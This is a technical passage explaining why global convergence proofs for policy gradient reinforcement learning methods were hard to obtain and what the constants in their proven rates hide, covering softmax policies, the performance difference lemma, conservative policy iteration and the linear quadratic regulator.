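# Global convergence of policy gradient methods: why proofs have been hard to obtain, and what the proven rates hide

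## What policy gradient methods do and what a convergence guarantee says

Policy gradient methods are algorithms for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions from rewards. The program chooses actions using a policy, a rule that turns adjustable numbers called parameters into a probability for each possible action. A policy gradient method works out which small change to the parameters would raise the expected reward fastest, takes a step in that direction, and repeats. Variants train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models.

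Two results about these methods look incompatible. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that a standard version of the algorithm converges to the best possible policy, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, proved that the same algorithm can need more than exponentially many updates to get even moderately close. Both proofs are correct, and both assume the algorithm has the true gradient at every step, so noise in the data can't explain the difference. The results are compatible because a 1/t rate omits a constant factor, which depends on the problem and can be very large.

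### States, values and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of a sequence of decisions. It consists of a finite set of states $\mathcal S$, a finite set of actions $\mathcal A$, a probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a)$. In a board game, the state is the position and an action is a move. Rewards below lie between 0 and 1, as in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019). Li and colleagues allow rewards from −1 to 1.

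Each MDP also has a distribution $\rho$ over starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$. A reward that arrives $k$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. These weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is usually called the effective horizon. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the effective horizon is 100, and rewards several hundred steps ahead hardly count. An MDP with a single state is called a bandit, and its actions are called arms.

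A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(a|s)$ to each action in each state. Three functions describe how good it is:

- The value $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb E\left[\sum_{k\ge 0} \gamma^k r(s_k,a_k) \mid s_0 = s\right]$ is the expected discounted reward from following $\pi$, starting at $s$. It lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$.
- The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the first action is $a$ and $\pi$ takes over afterwards.
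- The advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is positive when $a$ beats the average of what $\pi$ would do in $s$.

The aim is to find a policy $\pi^*$ that maximizes $V^\pi(\rho)$, the value of $\pi$ averaged over starting states. A classical theorem guarantees that a single policy can achieve the best value $V^*(s)$ from every state.

The theory also needs a measure of where a policy spends its time. The discounted state-visitation distribution is

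$$d^\pi_\rho(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k \Pr(s_k = s).$$

Suppose the process stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. Then $d^\pi_\rho(s)$ is the probability that it stops in state $s$.

Most of the theory concerns the tabular softmax policy. It has one free number $\theta(s,a)$, a logit, for every state and action, and turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising:

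$$\pi_\theta(a|s) = \frac{e^{\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\theta(s,b)}}.$$

A softmax policy never gives an action a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The best policy usually gives one action in each state probability 1, so gradient ascent can only approach it, by pushing some logits towards infinity.

### The policy gradient theorem

Softmax policy gradient is plain gradient ascent on these logits, with step size $\eta$:

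$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\nabla_\theta V^{\pi_{\theta_t}}(\rho).$$

The gradient looks awkward at first, because a change in $\theta$ alters the action probabilities and, through them, which states come up later. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, showed that the derivative of the state distribution nevertheless drops out of the formula. Their policy gradient theorem, with visitation weights scaled to sum to one, is

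$$\nabla_\theta V^{\pi_\theta}(\rho) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s} d^{\pi_\theta}_\rho(s)\sum_{a} Q^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\;\pi_\theta(a|s)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s).$$

Chi (2023), in *Policy optimization*, derives the policy gradient theorem in a few lines. The value of the first state is $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s_0)\,Q^{\pi_\theta}(s_0,a)$, and the product rule splits its gradient into two terms. The first contains $\nabla\pi_\theta$, which equals $\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, so it becomes an average over the policy's own actions. The second contains the gradient of $Q$, which is the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state. The reward doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the second term is $\gamma$ times the expected gradient of the next state's value, which can be split in the same way. Repeating the split produces one term per time step, and the discounted state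 probabilities in those terms add up to $d^{\pi_\theta}_\rho/(1-\gamma)$.

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ therefore turns an average over states into a discounted total. The visitation distribution weights each state by how often the current policy reaches it. The vector $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$, the score function, is the direction in parameter space that makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$, and $Q$ is what that action is worth. For the tabular softmax policy the whole expression collapses to

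$$\frac{\partial V^{\pi_\theta}(\rho)}{\partial\theta(s,a)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;d^{\pi_\theta}_\rho(s)\;\pi_\theta(a|s)\;A^{\pi_\theta}(s,a).$$

This is a product, so one small factor is enough to make it small. A small advantage is harmless, because switching to $a$ would gain or lose little. The other two factors are a problem because the logit barely moves, however good the action is, if the current policy rarely reaches $s$ or rarely takes $a$ there.

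### One update with two arms

A bandit shows this in its simplest form. There is one state and no future, so $\gamma = 0$, and the advantage of an arm is its reward minus the mean reward $\bar r = \sum_b \pi(b)r(b)$. The gradient for arm $a$ is

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial\theta(a)} = \pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - \bar r\big).$$

Differentiating the softmax confirms this. Raising $\theta(a)$ changes $\pi(a)$ at the rate $\pi(a)(1-\pi(a))$ and every other $\pi(b)$ at the rate $-\pi(a)\pi(b)$. Multiplying each rate by its action's reward and adding gives $\pi(a)r(a) - \pi(a)\bar r$.

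Suppose two arms have rewards 1 and 0 and both logits start at 0. Each arm then has probability 0.5, so the mean reward is 0.5. The gradient is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 for the good arm's logit and 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.25 for the bad arm's. With a step size of 0.4, one update moves the logits to 0.1 and −0.1, which raises the good arm's probability from 0.5 to about 0.55.

If the good arm instead starts at probability 0.01, the mean reward is 0.01 and the good arm's gradient is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. One update with the same step size raises its probability to about 0.01008. This policy is twice as far from the best reward as the first one, but one update improves it about 600 times less.

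### Exact and sampled gradients

Those calculations used the exact gradient, which depends on every reward and, in an MDP, every transition probability. A learning program usually doesn't have these values and can only act and observe the results.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this is enough to follow the gradient on average. In his algorithm, REINFORCE, the program draws an action $a$ from its policy, receives a reward $R$, and changes its parameters by

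$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a).$$

The number $b$ is a baseline against which the reward $R$ is compared. Williams proved that the average of this update over the random draw is $\eta$ times the true gradient, as long as $b$ doesn't depend on the action just drawn. For an episode of several steps with one reward at the end, the update multiplies $R-b$ by the sum of the scores from all the steps.

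The baseline does not change the average gradient estimate, because probabilities sum to one. The average score is $\sum_a\pi_\theta(a)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a) = \sum_a\nabla\pi_\theta(a) = \nabla 1 = 0$, so multiplying it by $b$ also gives zero. It can reduce the variance, though. In the earlier example of two arms with equal logits and no baseline, pulling the good arm gives an estimate of 0.5 for that arm's gradient and pulling the bad arm gives 0, which averages to the correct 0.25. With $b = 0.5$, either pull gives exactly 0.25, so the estimate has no variance.

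That is a lucky case. With the good arm at probability 0.01 and the baseline at the mean reward, 99 pulls in 100 give an estimate of 0.0001, and a pull of the good arm gives about 0.98. The average is the correct 0.0099, but nearly all of it comes from pulls of the good arm, which probably won't occur in a run of a few dozen.

In an MDP the usual baseline is the value $V^\pi(s)$, and subtracting it from $Q$ gives the advantage. In a bandit the baseline is often an average of past rewards. Course slides from the University of Edinburgh use the average of all rewards up to and including the current one. Strictly, this breaks Williams's condition, since the current reward depends on the current action. The effect is small, because the update is the same as if the baseline were the average of earlier rewards only and the step size were multiplied by $(t-1)/t$.

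### The performance difference lemma

A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and the best policy may be a long way off. The tool for comparing two policies at any distance is the performance difference lemma, which comes from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. It holds for every pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ and every distribution $\rho$ of starting states:

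$$V^{\pi}(\rho) = V^{\pi'}(\rho) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s} d^{\pi}_{\rho}(s)\sum_{a}\pi(a|s)\,A^{\pi'}(s,a).$$

The difference in value between $\pi$ and $\pi'$ is the discounted sum of the one-step gains made while following $\pi$. The gain at each state is how much better $\pi$'s action is than the average choice of $\pi'$, assuming $\pi'$ takes over from the next step on.

*Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) proves the lemma using a hybrid policy that takes its first action from $\pi$ and then follows $\pi'$. The hybrid's value minus that of $\pi'$ is the average advantage $A^{\pi'}(s_0,a)$ of that first action. The value of $\pi$ minus the hybrid's is $\gamma$ times the difference between $V^\pi$ and $V^{\pi'}$ at the next state. This is the original difference one step later, so repeating the argument leaves a discounted sum of advantages.

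Now let $\pi$ be the optimal policy and $\pi'$ the current one:

$$V^*(\rho) - V^{\pi_\theta}(\rho) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi^*}_\rho(s)\;\pi^*(a|s)\;A^{\pi_\theta}(s,a).$$

The distance from the best value and the softmax gradient above are both weighted sums of the same advantages, but with different weights. The weights in the distance depend on how often the optimal policy visits each state and takes each action there, while those in the gradient depend on how often the current policy does. If the current policy seldom visits the important states, or seldom takes the right action in them, the gradient can be nearly zero even when the distance is large.

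Two constants in the later theorems measure this discrepancy. The distribution mismatch coefficient measures it for states and is the largest value of $d^{\pi^*}_\rho(s)/\mu(s)$ over all states, where $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states in training (it need not equal $\rho$). The optimal-action constant $c$ measures it for actions and is the lowest probability that the policy gives to an optimal action in any state at any time during training.

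### Four strengths of guarantee

"The algorithm converges" can mean at least four things, from weakest to strongest:

1. The gradient tends to zero, so the algorithm approaches a stationary point. That point need not be the best policy, or even a good one. Agarwal and colleagues call this the "folklore guarantee" for policy gradient methods.
2. The value tends to $V^*$ as the number of updates goes to infinity. This is global convergence, with no information about when. Agarwal and colleagues proved it for softmax policy gradient with exact gradients. In their summary of iteration counts, that algorithm's entry is the single word "asymptotic", where the others have formulas.
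3. The error after $t$ updates is below some explicit function of $t$, up to a constant that nobody has expressed in terms of the problem. The 1/t result for softmax policy gradient belongs here, because its constant contains $c$, and $c$ depends on the whole course of training.
4. The error is below an explicit function of $t$ and of every parameter of the problem.

An example of the last kind is Agarwal and colleagues' bound for the natural policy gradient, a method that rescales the gradient to account for how parameter changes affect the policy's probabilities. With exact gradients, the method comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best value after at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ updates. Anyone can put in numbers to see whether this guarantee is useful. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, which is one percent of the largest possible value, the bound is 20,000 updates, regardless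 of how many states the MDP has.

Convergence rates with an unspecified constant are still common. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) studies continuous states and actions, adds a bonus to the objective for keeping the policy random, and treats training as a continuous flow instead of separate updates. It proves that the error in this modified objective shrinks like $e^{-Ct}$ "for some $C>0$". This is an advance over knowing only that the error eventually vanishes, but convergence could still be slow. If $C$ were $10^{-12}$, halving the error bound would take about $7\times10^{11}$ units of time.

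### What O(1/t) hides

An error is $O(1/t)$ if, for some constant $C$, it stays below $C/t$ once $t$ is large enough. The notation omits $C$.

Suppose one algorithm has a proven error bound of $10/t$ and another has $K/t$ with $K = 10^{30}$. Both bounds are $O(1/t)$, and both fall tenfold whenever $t$ grows tenfold. To guarantee an error of 0.01, the first algorithm needs 1,000 updates and the second needs $10^{32}$, which would take about $3\times10^{18}$ years at a million updates per second. In a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1, every policy's expected reward is within 1 of the best possible, so the bound $K/t$ is uninformative until $t$ exceeds $10^{30}$.

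This much is a familiar warning about large constants. For policy gradients there is a further problem, which is that $C$ may depend on the MDP. Consider two statements:

- For every MDP there is a constant $C$ such that the error is at most $C/t$.
- There is a constant $C$ such that, for every MDP, the error is at most $C/t$.

Mei and colleagues proved a statement of the first form. Li and colleagues refuted the second, and even much weaker versions of it, by constructing MDPs whose constants grow extremely fast with the number of states and the effective horizon. The two results are consistent because each of these MDPs still has a finite constant. In a lecture, Chi writes the 2020 iteration count as $c(|\mathcal S|,|\mathcal A|,\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\cdots)\,O(1/\varepsilon)$ and asks whether the rate is "good, bad or ugly", a fair question about any bound multiplied by an unspecified function.

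### Upper and lower bounds, updates and samples

The guarantees so far are upper bounds on the number of updates the algorithm needs on any problem that meets the assumptions. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound for one particular algorithm, and proving it takes only one bad problem of each size. That algorithm could therefore still converge quickly on most problems people care about. An upper bound with an enormous constant doesn't rule out fast convergence either, because the proof may greatly overestimate the number of updates needed.

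This makes it risky to rank algorithms by their upper bounds, as Li and colleagues point out. In 2020, the natural policy gradient had a far better bound than softmax policy gradient. This may have been because softmax policy gradient was slower or because its analysis was looser. Only a lower bound for softmax policy gradient could distinguish between these explanations.

Some bounds are also on iteration complexity, the number of updates needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best value, while others are on sample complexity, the number of interactions with the environment needed to do so. Theorems that assume exact gradients bound only iteration complexity. This is an odd assumption for a learning algorithm, since anyone who could compute exact gradients would know the whole MDP and could solve it by dynamic programming. But it separates the difficulty of optimization from the difficulty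 of estimating gradients. If an algorithm is slow even with exact gradients, collecting more data per update won't fix that.

The number of iterations can be far smaller than the number of steps of experience needed to carry them out. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of states with a goal at the right-hand end, in which two of the three actions lead left and one leads right. A policy that picks uniformly at random takes $3(2^n - n - 1)$ steps on average to reach the goal from the far left, which for $n = 50$ is on the order of $10^{15}$. Until it reaches the goal, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero. The exact gradient at the same policy is tiny but points in the right direction. An update that counts as one iteration in a theorem about exact gradients can therefore require about $10^{15}$ steps before a program learning from experience can even begin to estimate it.

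In 2002, Kakade and Langford asked, "After a reasonable number of policy updates, what performance level is obtained?" They were interested in this rather than the quality of the policy after unlimited time, and wrote that they knew of no analysis that answered the question for gradient methods.

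## 1992 to 2017: guarantees of reaching a stationary point, and why more was hard

Before 2018, most theorems about policy gradient methods showed either that the updates follow the gradient on average or that the gradient eventually becomes small. Neither result bounds the gap between the learned policy's value and the best achievable value.

### What the early theorems proved

Williams's theorem shows that a single REINFORCE update follows the gradient on average, which doesn't imply that the algorithm converges. Williams acknowledged that he had no convergence result. He expected the algorithm to reach a local maximum if it converged, but wrote that "there need be no such convergence."

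He also described a two-armed bandit on which the algorithm can converge to the wrong arm. Its one parameter, $p$, is the probability of pulling the better arm. After a reward $r$, the update moves $p$ a fraction $\eta r$ of the way towards 1 if the algorithm pulled the better arm, and towards 0 if it pulled the worse one. On average $p$ rises by $\eta p(1-p)$ times the difference in rewards, so the expected update always favours the better arm. But each pull of the worse arm makes another more likely, so after an unlucky start $p$ can converge to 0.

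Suppose the arms give rewards of 1 and 0.5, $\eta = 0.5$, and $p$ starts at 0.5. Each pull of the worse arm multiplies $p$ by 0.75. If the program keeps pulling the worse arm, the chance of pulling it on each step is 0.5, then 0.625, then 0.719, and so on towards 1. The product of these probabilities converges to about 0.09, so in about 9 percent of runs the program never pulls the better arm. A smaller $\eta$ makes this rarer but still possible.

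Sutton and colleagues did prove a convergence theorem. Their setting was a program that doesn't know $Q^\pi$ and uses a learned approximation $f_w$ with weights $w$. Errors in $f_w$ would normally distort the gradient. They showed that the distortion vanishes under two conditions. One is that $f_w$ is "compatible" with the policy, meaning that $\nabla_w f_w = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. The other is that $w$ is a least-squares fit to $Q^\pi$ on the states and actions the policy produces, which implies

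$$\sum_s d^\pi(s)\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\big[Q^\pi(s,a) - f_w(s,a)\big]\,\nabla_w f_w(s,a) = 0.$$

Substituting the first condition into the equation turns its left-hand side into the error that $f_w$ causes in the policy gradient (up to scaling), so that error is zero. For a tabular softmax policy, the compatible $f_w$ is the weight for each state and action minus the average weight in that state under the policy, so it approximates the advantage.

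The convergence theorem assumes that the program finds this fit exactly before every update, that rewards and the policy's second derivatives are bounded, and that step sizes shrink to zero while their sum diverges. Under these assumptions, the gradient tends to zero. The paper's abstract describes this as convergence to a "locally optimal policy", which is a stronger claim, because the gradient is also zero at saddle points and minima.

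*On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, by Konda and Tsitsiklis, removed the requirement of an exact fit. In its algorithms, a critic estimates $Q$ from one continuous run while an actor adjusts the policy. The actor's steps shrink faster than the critic's, so the critic's estimates can track the changing policy. Konda and Tsitsiklis proved that, with probability one, the limit inferior of the gradient norm is zero for one type of critic, and below any chosen $\varepsilon$ for another type with suitable settings. A limit inferior of zero means that the gradient gets arbitrarily small again and again, though it could grow in between.

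The proof also assumes that the program always has a reasonable chance of reaching one particular state within a fixed number of steps, whatever policies it uses. If every state is reachable under every policy, this assumption holds as long as all action probabilities stay above some positive level. A softmax policy approaching a deterministic optimum violates this bound on the action probabilities.

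### The standard bound on the gradient

These theorems don't depend much on reinforcement learning. They apply a general fact about gradient ascent on smooth functions. A function is smooth with constant $L$ if its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. With exact gradients and step size $1/L$, each update then raises $V$ by at least $\|\nabla V\|^2/(2L)$. The total rise can't exceed the initial distance from the best value, so after $T$ updates

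$$\min_{t<T}\|\nabla V^{\pi_{\theta_t}}(\rho)\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\big(V^*(\rho)-V^{\pi_{\theta_0}}(\rho)\big)}{T}}.$$

The smallest gradient norm is thus of order $1/\sqrt T$. Yuan, Gower and Lazaric (2021), in *A general sample complexity analysis of vanilla policy gradient*, use one set of assumptions to recover both this rate and the corresponding rate for sampled gradients. Reaching a gradient norm of $\varepsilon$ requires on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates with exact gradients, or about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples when the gradients are estimated.

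Even this modest guarantee can require many updates. For tabular softmax policies, $L = 8/(1-\gamma)^3$ is a valid constant, which is 8,000 when $\gamma = 0.9$. If the initial policy's value is 10 below the optimal value, the largest possible gap, the bound guarantees a gradient norm of 0.01 after 1.6 billion updates.

A policy with a gradient norm of about 0.01 may still be far from optimal. In a bandit with two arms that pay 1 and 0, the gradient norm is $\sqrt2\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the good arm. The norm is 0.014 both at $p = 0.99$, where the policy is nearly optimal, and at $p = 0.01$, where it is nearly as bad as possible. A proof that a small gradient implies a high value therefore needs some further property of the objective function.

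### Averaging two optimal policies can give a worse one

If the objective were concave, reaching a stationary point would be enough, because every stationary point of a concave function is a global maximum. A function is concave if its value at any point between two others is at least the corresponding weighted average of their values.

Expected reward isn't concave, even when the parameters are a table of action probabilities. One example is an MDP with $\gamma = 0.9$ that starts in state $s_0$. Stopping there gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the episode. Continuing gives no reward and leads to $s_1$, where the right action gives a reward of 1, the wrong action gives 0, and either one ends the episode. If the policy continues with probability $p$ and picks the right action in $s_1$ with probability $q$, its value is $0.9(1-p) + 0.9\,pq$.

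| Policy | $p$ | $q$ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, then act correctly | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Stop at once | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.675 |

Both original policies are optimal from $s_0$. The one that stops would pick the wrong action in $s_1$, but this doesn't lower its return because it never reaches $s_1$. The averaged policy does worse because it reaches $s_1$ half the time and then picks the wrong action half the time. The product $pq$ causes this, and products like it appear whenever a reward depends on more than one decision.

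Under softmax, expected reward is not concave in the logits even with a single state, where it is linear in the probabilities. In the bandit with rewards 1 and 0, averaging the logits of the policies with $p = 0.01$ and $p = 0.5$ gives a policy with $p \approx 0.09$. Its expected reward is also about 0.09, below the two policies' average of 0.255. Agarwal and colleagues state non-concavity as a lemma for both kinds of parameter.

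Many non-concave functions have no bad stationary points, and the lemma doesn't show that expected reward has any. Agarwal and colleagues concluded from their later convergence proofs that non-concavity isn't the fundamental difficulty. They put more weight on insufficient exploration, and their main example of it is a chain of states.

### A chain with almost no gradient

The chain has states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_{H+1}$, and the program starts in $s_0$. Of the four actions, $a_1$ leads one state forward and the others lead back. The only reward is 1, for taking $a_1$ in the last state. The discount factor is $\gamma = H/(H+1)$, which makes the effective horizon $H+1$, long enough that discounting doesn't make the reward negligible.

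A policy that picks actions uniformly takes, on average, three steps back for every step forward. By the standard formula for a biased random walk, its chance of reaching the end from $s_1$ before it returns to $s_0$ is $2/(3^{H+1}-1)$. For $H = 20$, that is about 2 in 10 billion.

As in Kakade and Langford's chain, a program learning from samples makes no progress here. The exact gradient is also tiny in every state. Near the start, the policy visits the states often, but moving forward has almost no advantage because the policy will almost certainly fall back before reaching the reward. Moving forward has a large advantage near the end, but the policy almost never gets there. At state $s_i$, the frequency of visits is roughly proportional to $3^{-i}$ and the advantage to $3^{-(H-i)}$, so their product is about $3^{-H}$ everywhere.

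Agarwal and colleagues prove that if a policy gives $a_1$ a probability below 1/4 in every state and gives every action a positive probability, then the gradient with respect to the action probabilities has norm at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$. The same bound holds for higher derivatives, up to order $H/(40\log(2H)) - 1$. Yet the policy's value is at least $(H+1)/8 - (H+1)^2/3^H$ below the optimal value.

The constants are loose, and the formula applies to the gradient only when $H$ exceeds about 560. For $H = 1000$, the first and second derivatives are, by the formula, below $10^{-119}$ for policies whose value is at least 125 below the best. In double-precision arithmetic, adding $10^{-119}$ to a probability of 0.2 leaves it unchanged.

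The higher derivatives matter because optimization theory has methods for escaping saddle points, where the gradient vanishes but the function still curves upwards in some direction. This chain has no curvature that these methods can use. A fixed initialization cannot avoid the problem either, because relabelling the actions can always give the useful one a low initial probability.

This is a limitation of searching for small gradients, though. Algorithms that explore systematically, such as E³ and R-MAX, solve the chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially. The result also depends on starting every episode in $s_0$. If training also started episodes near the reward, the gradient there would be large.

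### An optimum at infinite logits

Softmax policies still pose difficulties even when episodes can start in any state. The visitation and probability factors in the softmax gradient are then positive at any finite logits, so the gradient can be zero only if every advantage is zero. If every advantage is zero, the performance difference lemma implies that all policies are equally good.

So in any MDP where the choice of policy matters, a softmax policy has no stationary points at finite logits. Its gradient tends to zero only when some logits go to infinity. The gradient vanishes in this way near every deterministic policy, including the worst, and an MDP with 10 states and 4 actions has about a million deterministic policies.

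Textbook convergence rates also don't apply, because no finite parameter vector is optimal. Even for concave functions, the usual bound on the error after $T$ updates is proportional to $\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|^2/T$, where $\theta^*$ is the best parameter vector, and here the distance $\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|$ is infinite.

The slowdown is visible in the bandit with rewards 1 and 0. With equal initial logits and step size 0.4, the good arm reaches probability 0.99 after about 130 updates, when the logits differ by 4.6. The difference only has to grow to 6.9 for the probability to reach 0.999, but that takes about 1,260 updates in total.

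### Data that change with the policy

In supervised learning, the frequency of each training example stays fixed while the model changes. In a policy gradient method, updating the policy also changes the data, so improvement in one state may lead the policy to visit another state less often and learn more slowly there.

Kakade and Langford give an example with two states, $i$ and $j$, and a tabular softmax policy. At first the agent spends 80 percent of its time in $i$ and 20 percent in $j$. Learning to stay in $i$ raises the reward quickly, so the agent visits $j$ less and less, until its share of time there falls as low as $10^{-7}$. The gradient for each logit is proportional to how often the agent visits that state, so this drop alone slows learning in $j$ by a factor of two million. The average reward stays on a plateau for on the order of $10^7$ time units, even with exact gradients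 and infinitesimal steps.

Their remedy was to start training from a distribution $\mu$ spread over many states, which they call a restart distribution. This requires a simulator that the designer can set to chosen states. That is a weaker requirement than full knowledge of the MDP, but a robot in the physical world usually can't meet it. Changing the starting distribution doesn't change the goal, since some policy is optimal from every state at once.

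### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford combined the restart distribution with cautious updates, in an algorithm called conservative policy iteration. It uses a procedure that proposes a policy $\pi'$, usually by choosing actions that look better than those of the current policy $\pi$. Switching to $\pi'$ completely can backfire, because $\pi'$ may visit states where its choices are bad. The algorithm mixes the two instead:

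$$\pi_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\pi + \alpha\,\pi'.$$

The quantity to estimate is the policy advantage $\mathbb A$, which is the average advantage of the actions of $\pi'$ in the states that $\pi$ visits when started from $\mu$. Kakade and Langford multiply all values by $1-\gamma$, so that they lie between 0 and 1 when rewards do. On that scale they show that

$$V^{\pi_{\text{new}}}(\mu) - V^{\pi}(\mu) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb A - \frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

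The gain is proportional to $\alpha$ and the possible loss to $\alpha^2$. Until the new policy first takes an action from $\pi'$, it visits states exactly as often as the old one, and the estimate of $\mathbb A$ is right. The loss arises only when the policy takes a second or later action from $\pi'$ in the same episode. *Safe Policy Iteration* gives the same reason for small updates in general: one policy's action values predict another's performance well if the two visit similar states.

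The best choice is $\alpha = (1-\gamma)\mathbb A/4$, which guarantees an improvement of $\mathbb A^2/8$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\mathbb A = 0.1$, the new policy takes its actions from $\pi'$ only 0.25 percent of the time, and the guaranteed improvement is 0.00125.

If the proposals come within $\varepsilon$ of the largest possible policy advantage, the algorithm stops, with high probability, after at most $72/\varepsilon^2$ proposals. At that point no policy has a policy advantage of $2\varepsilon$ or more. To turn this into a bound on value, Kakade and Langford apply the performance difference lemma and then replace the optimal policy's state frequencies with the current policy's, at the cost of the largest ratio between them:

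$$V^*(\rho) - V^\pi(\rho) \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^*}_\rho(s)}{d^\pi_\mu(s)} \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^*}_\rho(s)}{\mu(s)}.$$

The second inequality holds because the first step of each episode alone gives state $s$ a weight of $(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$. The last ratio is the distribution mismatch coefficient.

This answered their question about the performance reached after a reasonable number of updates, but only if a very large number counts as reasonable. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a ratio of 10, guaranteeing a value within 0.1 of the best requires $\varepsilon = 5\times10^{-5}$, and the bound then allows up to 29 billion proposals. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, but the bound can still depend on it through the ratio, which may be as large as the number of states when $\mu$ is uniform.

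The algorithm itself didn't become a standard tool. Each update adds another policy to the mixture, so memory use keeps growing, and Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this discouraged practitioners from using it. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), no version with function approximation yet keeps the guarantee of improvement at every step.

The bound on value proved more useful. The policy advantage, divided by $1-\gamma$, is the slope of $V$ as the policy starts to move from $\pi$ towards $\pi'$. When no policy has a large policy advantage, $V$ does not rise steeply in any of these directions, so $\pi$ is close to a stationary point. Kakade and Langford had therefore shown that a policy close to stationary in this sense is also close to optimal, provided that training covers the states the optimal policy visits. *Local Policy Search in a Convex Space and Conservative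 Policy Iteration* (Scherrer and Geist, 2014) generalized the approach, and Agarwal and colleagues later used it to analyse gradient ascent.

But this slope is with respect to action probabilities, while softmax policy gradient differentiates with respect to logits. In the bandit where the good arm has probability $p = 0.01$, the slope towards the best policy is 0.99, but the gradient for the good arm's logit is 0.0099. The softmax gradient is small even though, as the bound correctly implies, the policy is far from stationary.

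## 2018 and 2019: the first proofs of global convergence and their assumptions

The missing property is gradient domination, an inequality that bounds the gap between a policy's value and the best value in terms of the size of the gradient. With it, a proof that training reaches a stationary point also proves that training reaches the best policy. Researchers established it for a classical control problem in 2018 and for finite MDPs in 2019. Both proofs use the performance difference lemma, and both assume that training covers the states the best policy visits.

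### The linear quadratic regulator

The control problem is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), and the proof comes from Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*. The state $x_t$ and the action $u_t$ are vectors, for instance the positions and speeds of a machine's parts and the forces on them. The state changes linearly and the cost is quadratic:

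$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t, \qquad \text{cost} = \sum_{t\ge 0}\big(x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t\big).$$

The positive definite matrices $Q$ and $R$ penalise states far from zero and large actions, respectively. The starting state is random, and the aim is to minimise the expected undiscounted cost. Some linear rule $u_t = -K^*x_t$ is optimal, so it is enough to minimise the expected cost $C(K)$ over matrices $K$. Control theory already provides a way to compute $K^*$ from $A$ and $B$ by solving a matrix equation, so LQR can be used to test whether gradient descent finds the same answer.

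The difficulty is that $C$ isn't convex. Fazel and colleagues take $A$ and $B$ to be the 3×3 identity matrix and give two controllers that turn the dynamics into $x_{t+1} = M_1x_t$ and $x_{t+1} = M_2x_t$, with

$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 10\\ 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 10 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\\ 1 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The cube of each matrix is zero, so either controller brings every state to zero within three steps. The average of the two matrices has an eigenvalue of $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$. From almost any starting state, the averaged controller multiplies the state by 5 every two steps after the first, so the cost is infinite. The cost is therefore not convex in the controller, because a convex function can't be finite at two points and infinite halfway between them.

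### Gradient domination for LQR

The gradient of the cost is a product, like the softmax gradient:

$$\nabla C(K) = 2E_K\Sigma_K.$$

The matrix $\Sigma_K = \mathbb E\sum_t x_tx_t^\top$ measures how far the state moves in each direction under $K$. The other factor is $E_K = (R+B^\top P_KB)K - B^\top P_KA$, where $x^\top P_Kx$ is the cost of starting in $x$ and using $K$ throughout. $E_K$ is zero exactly when no change to a single action would lower the cost.

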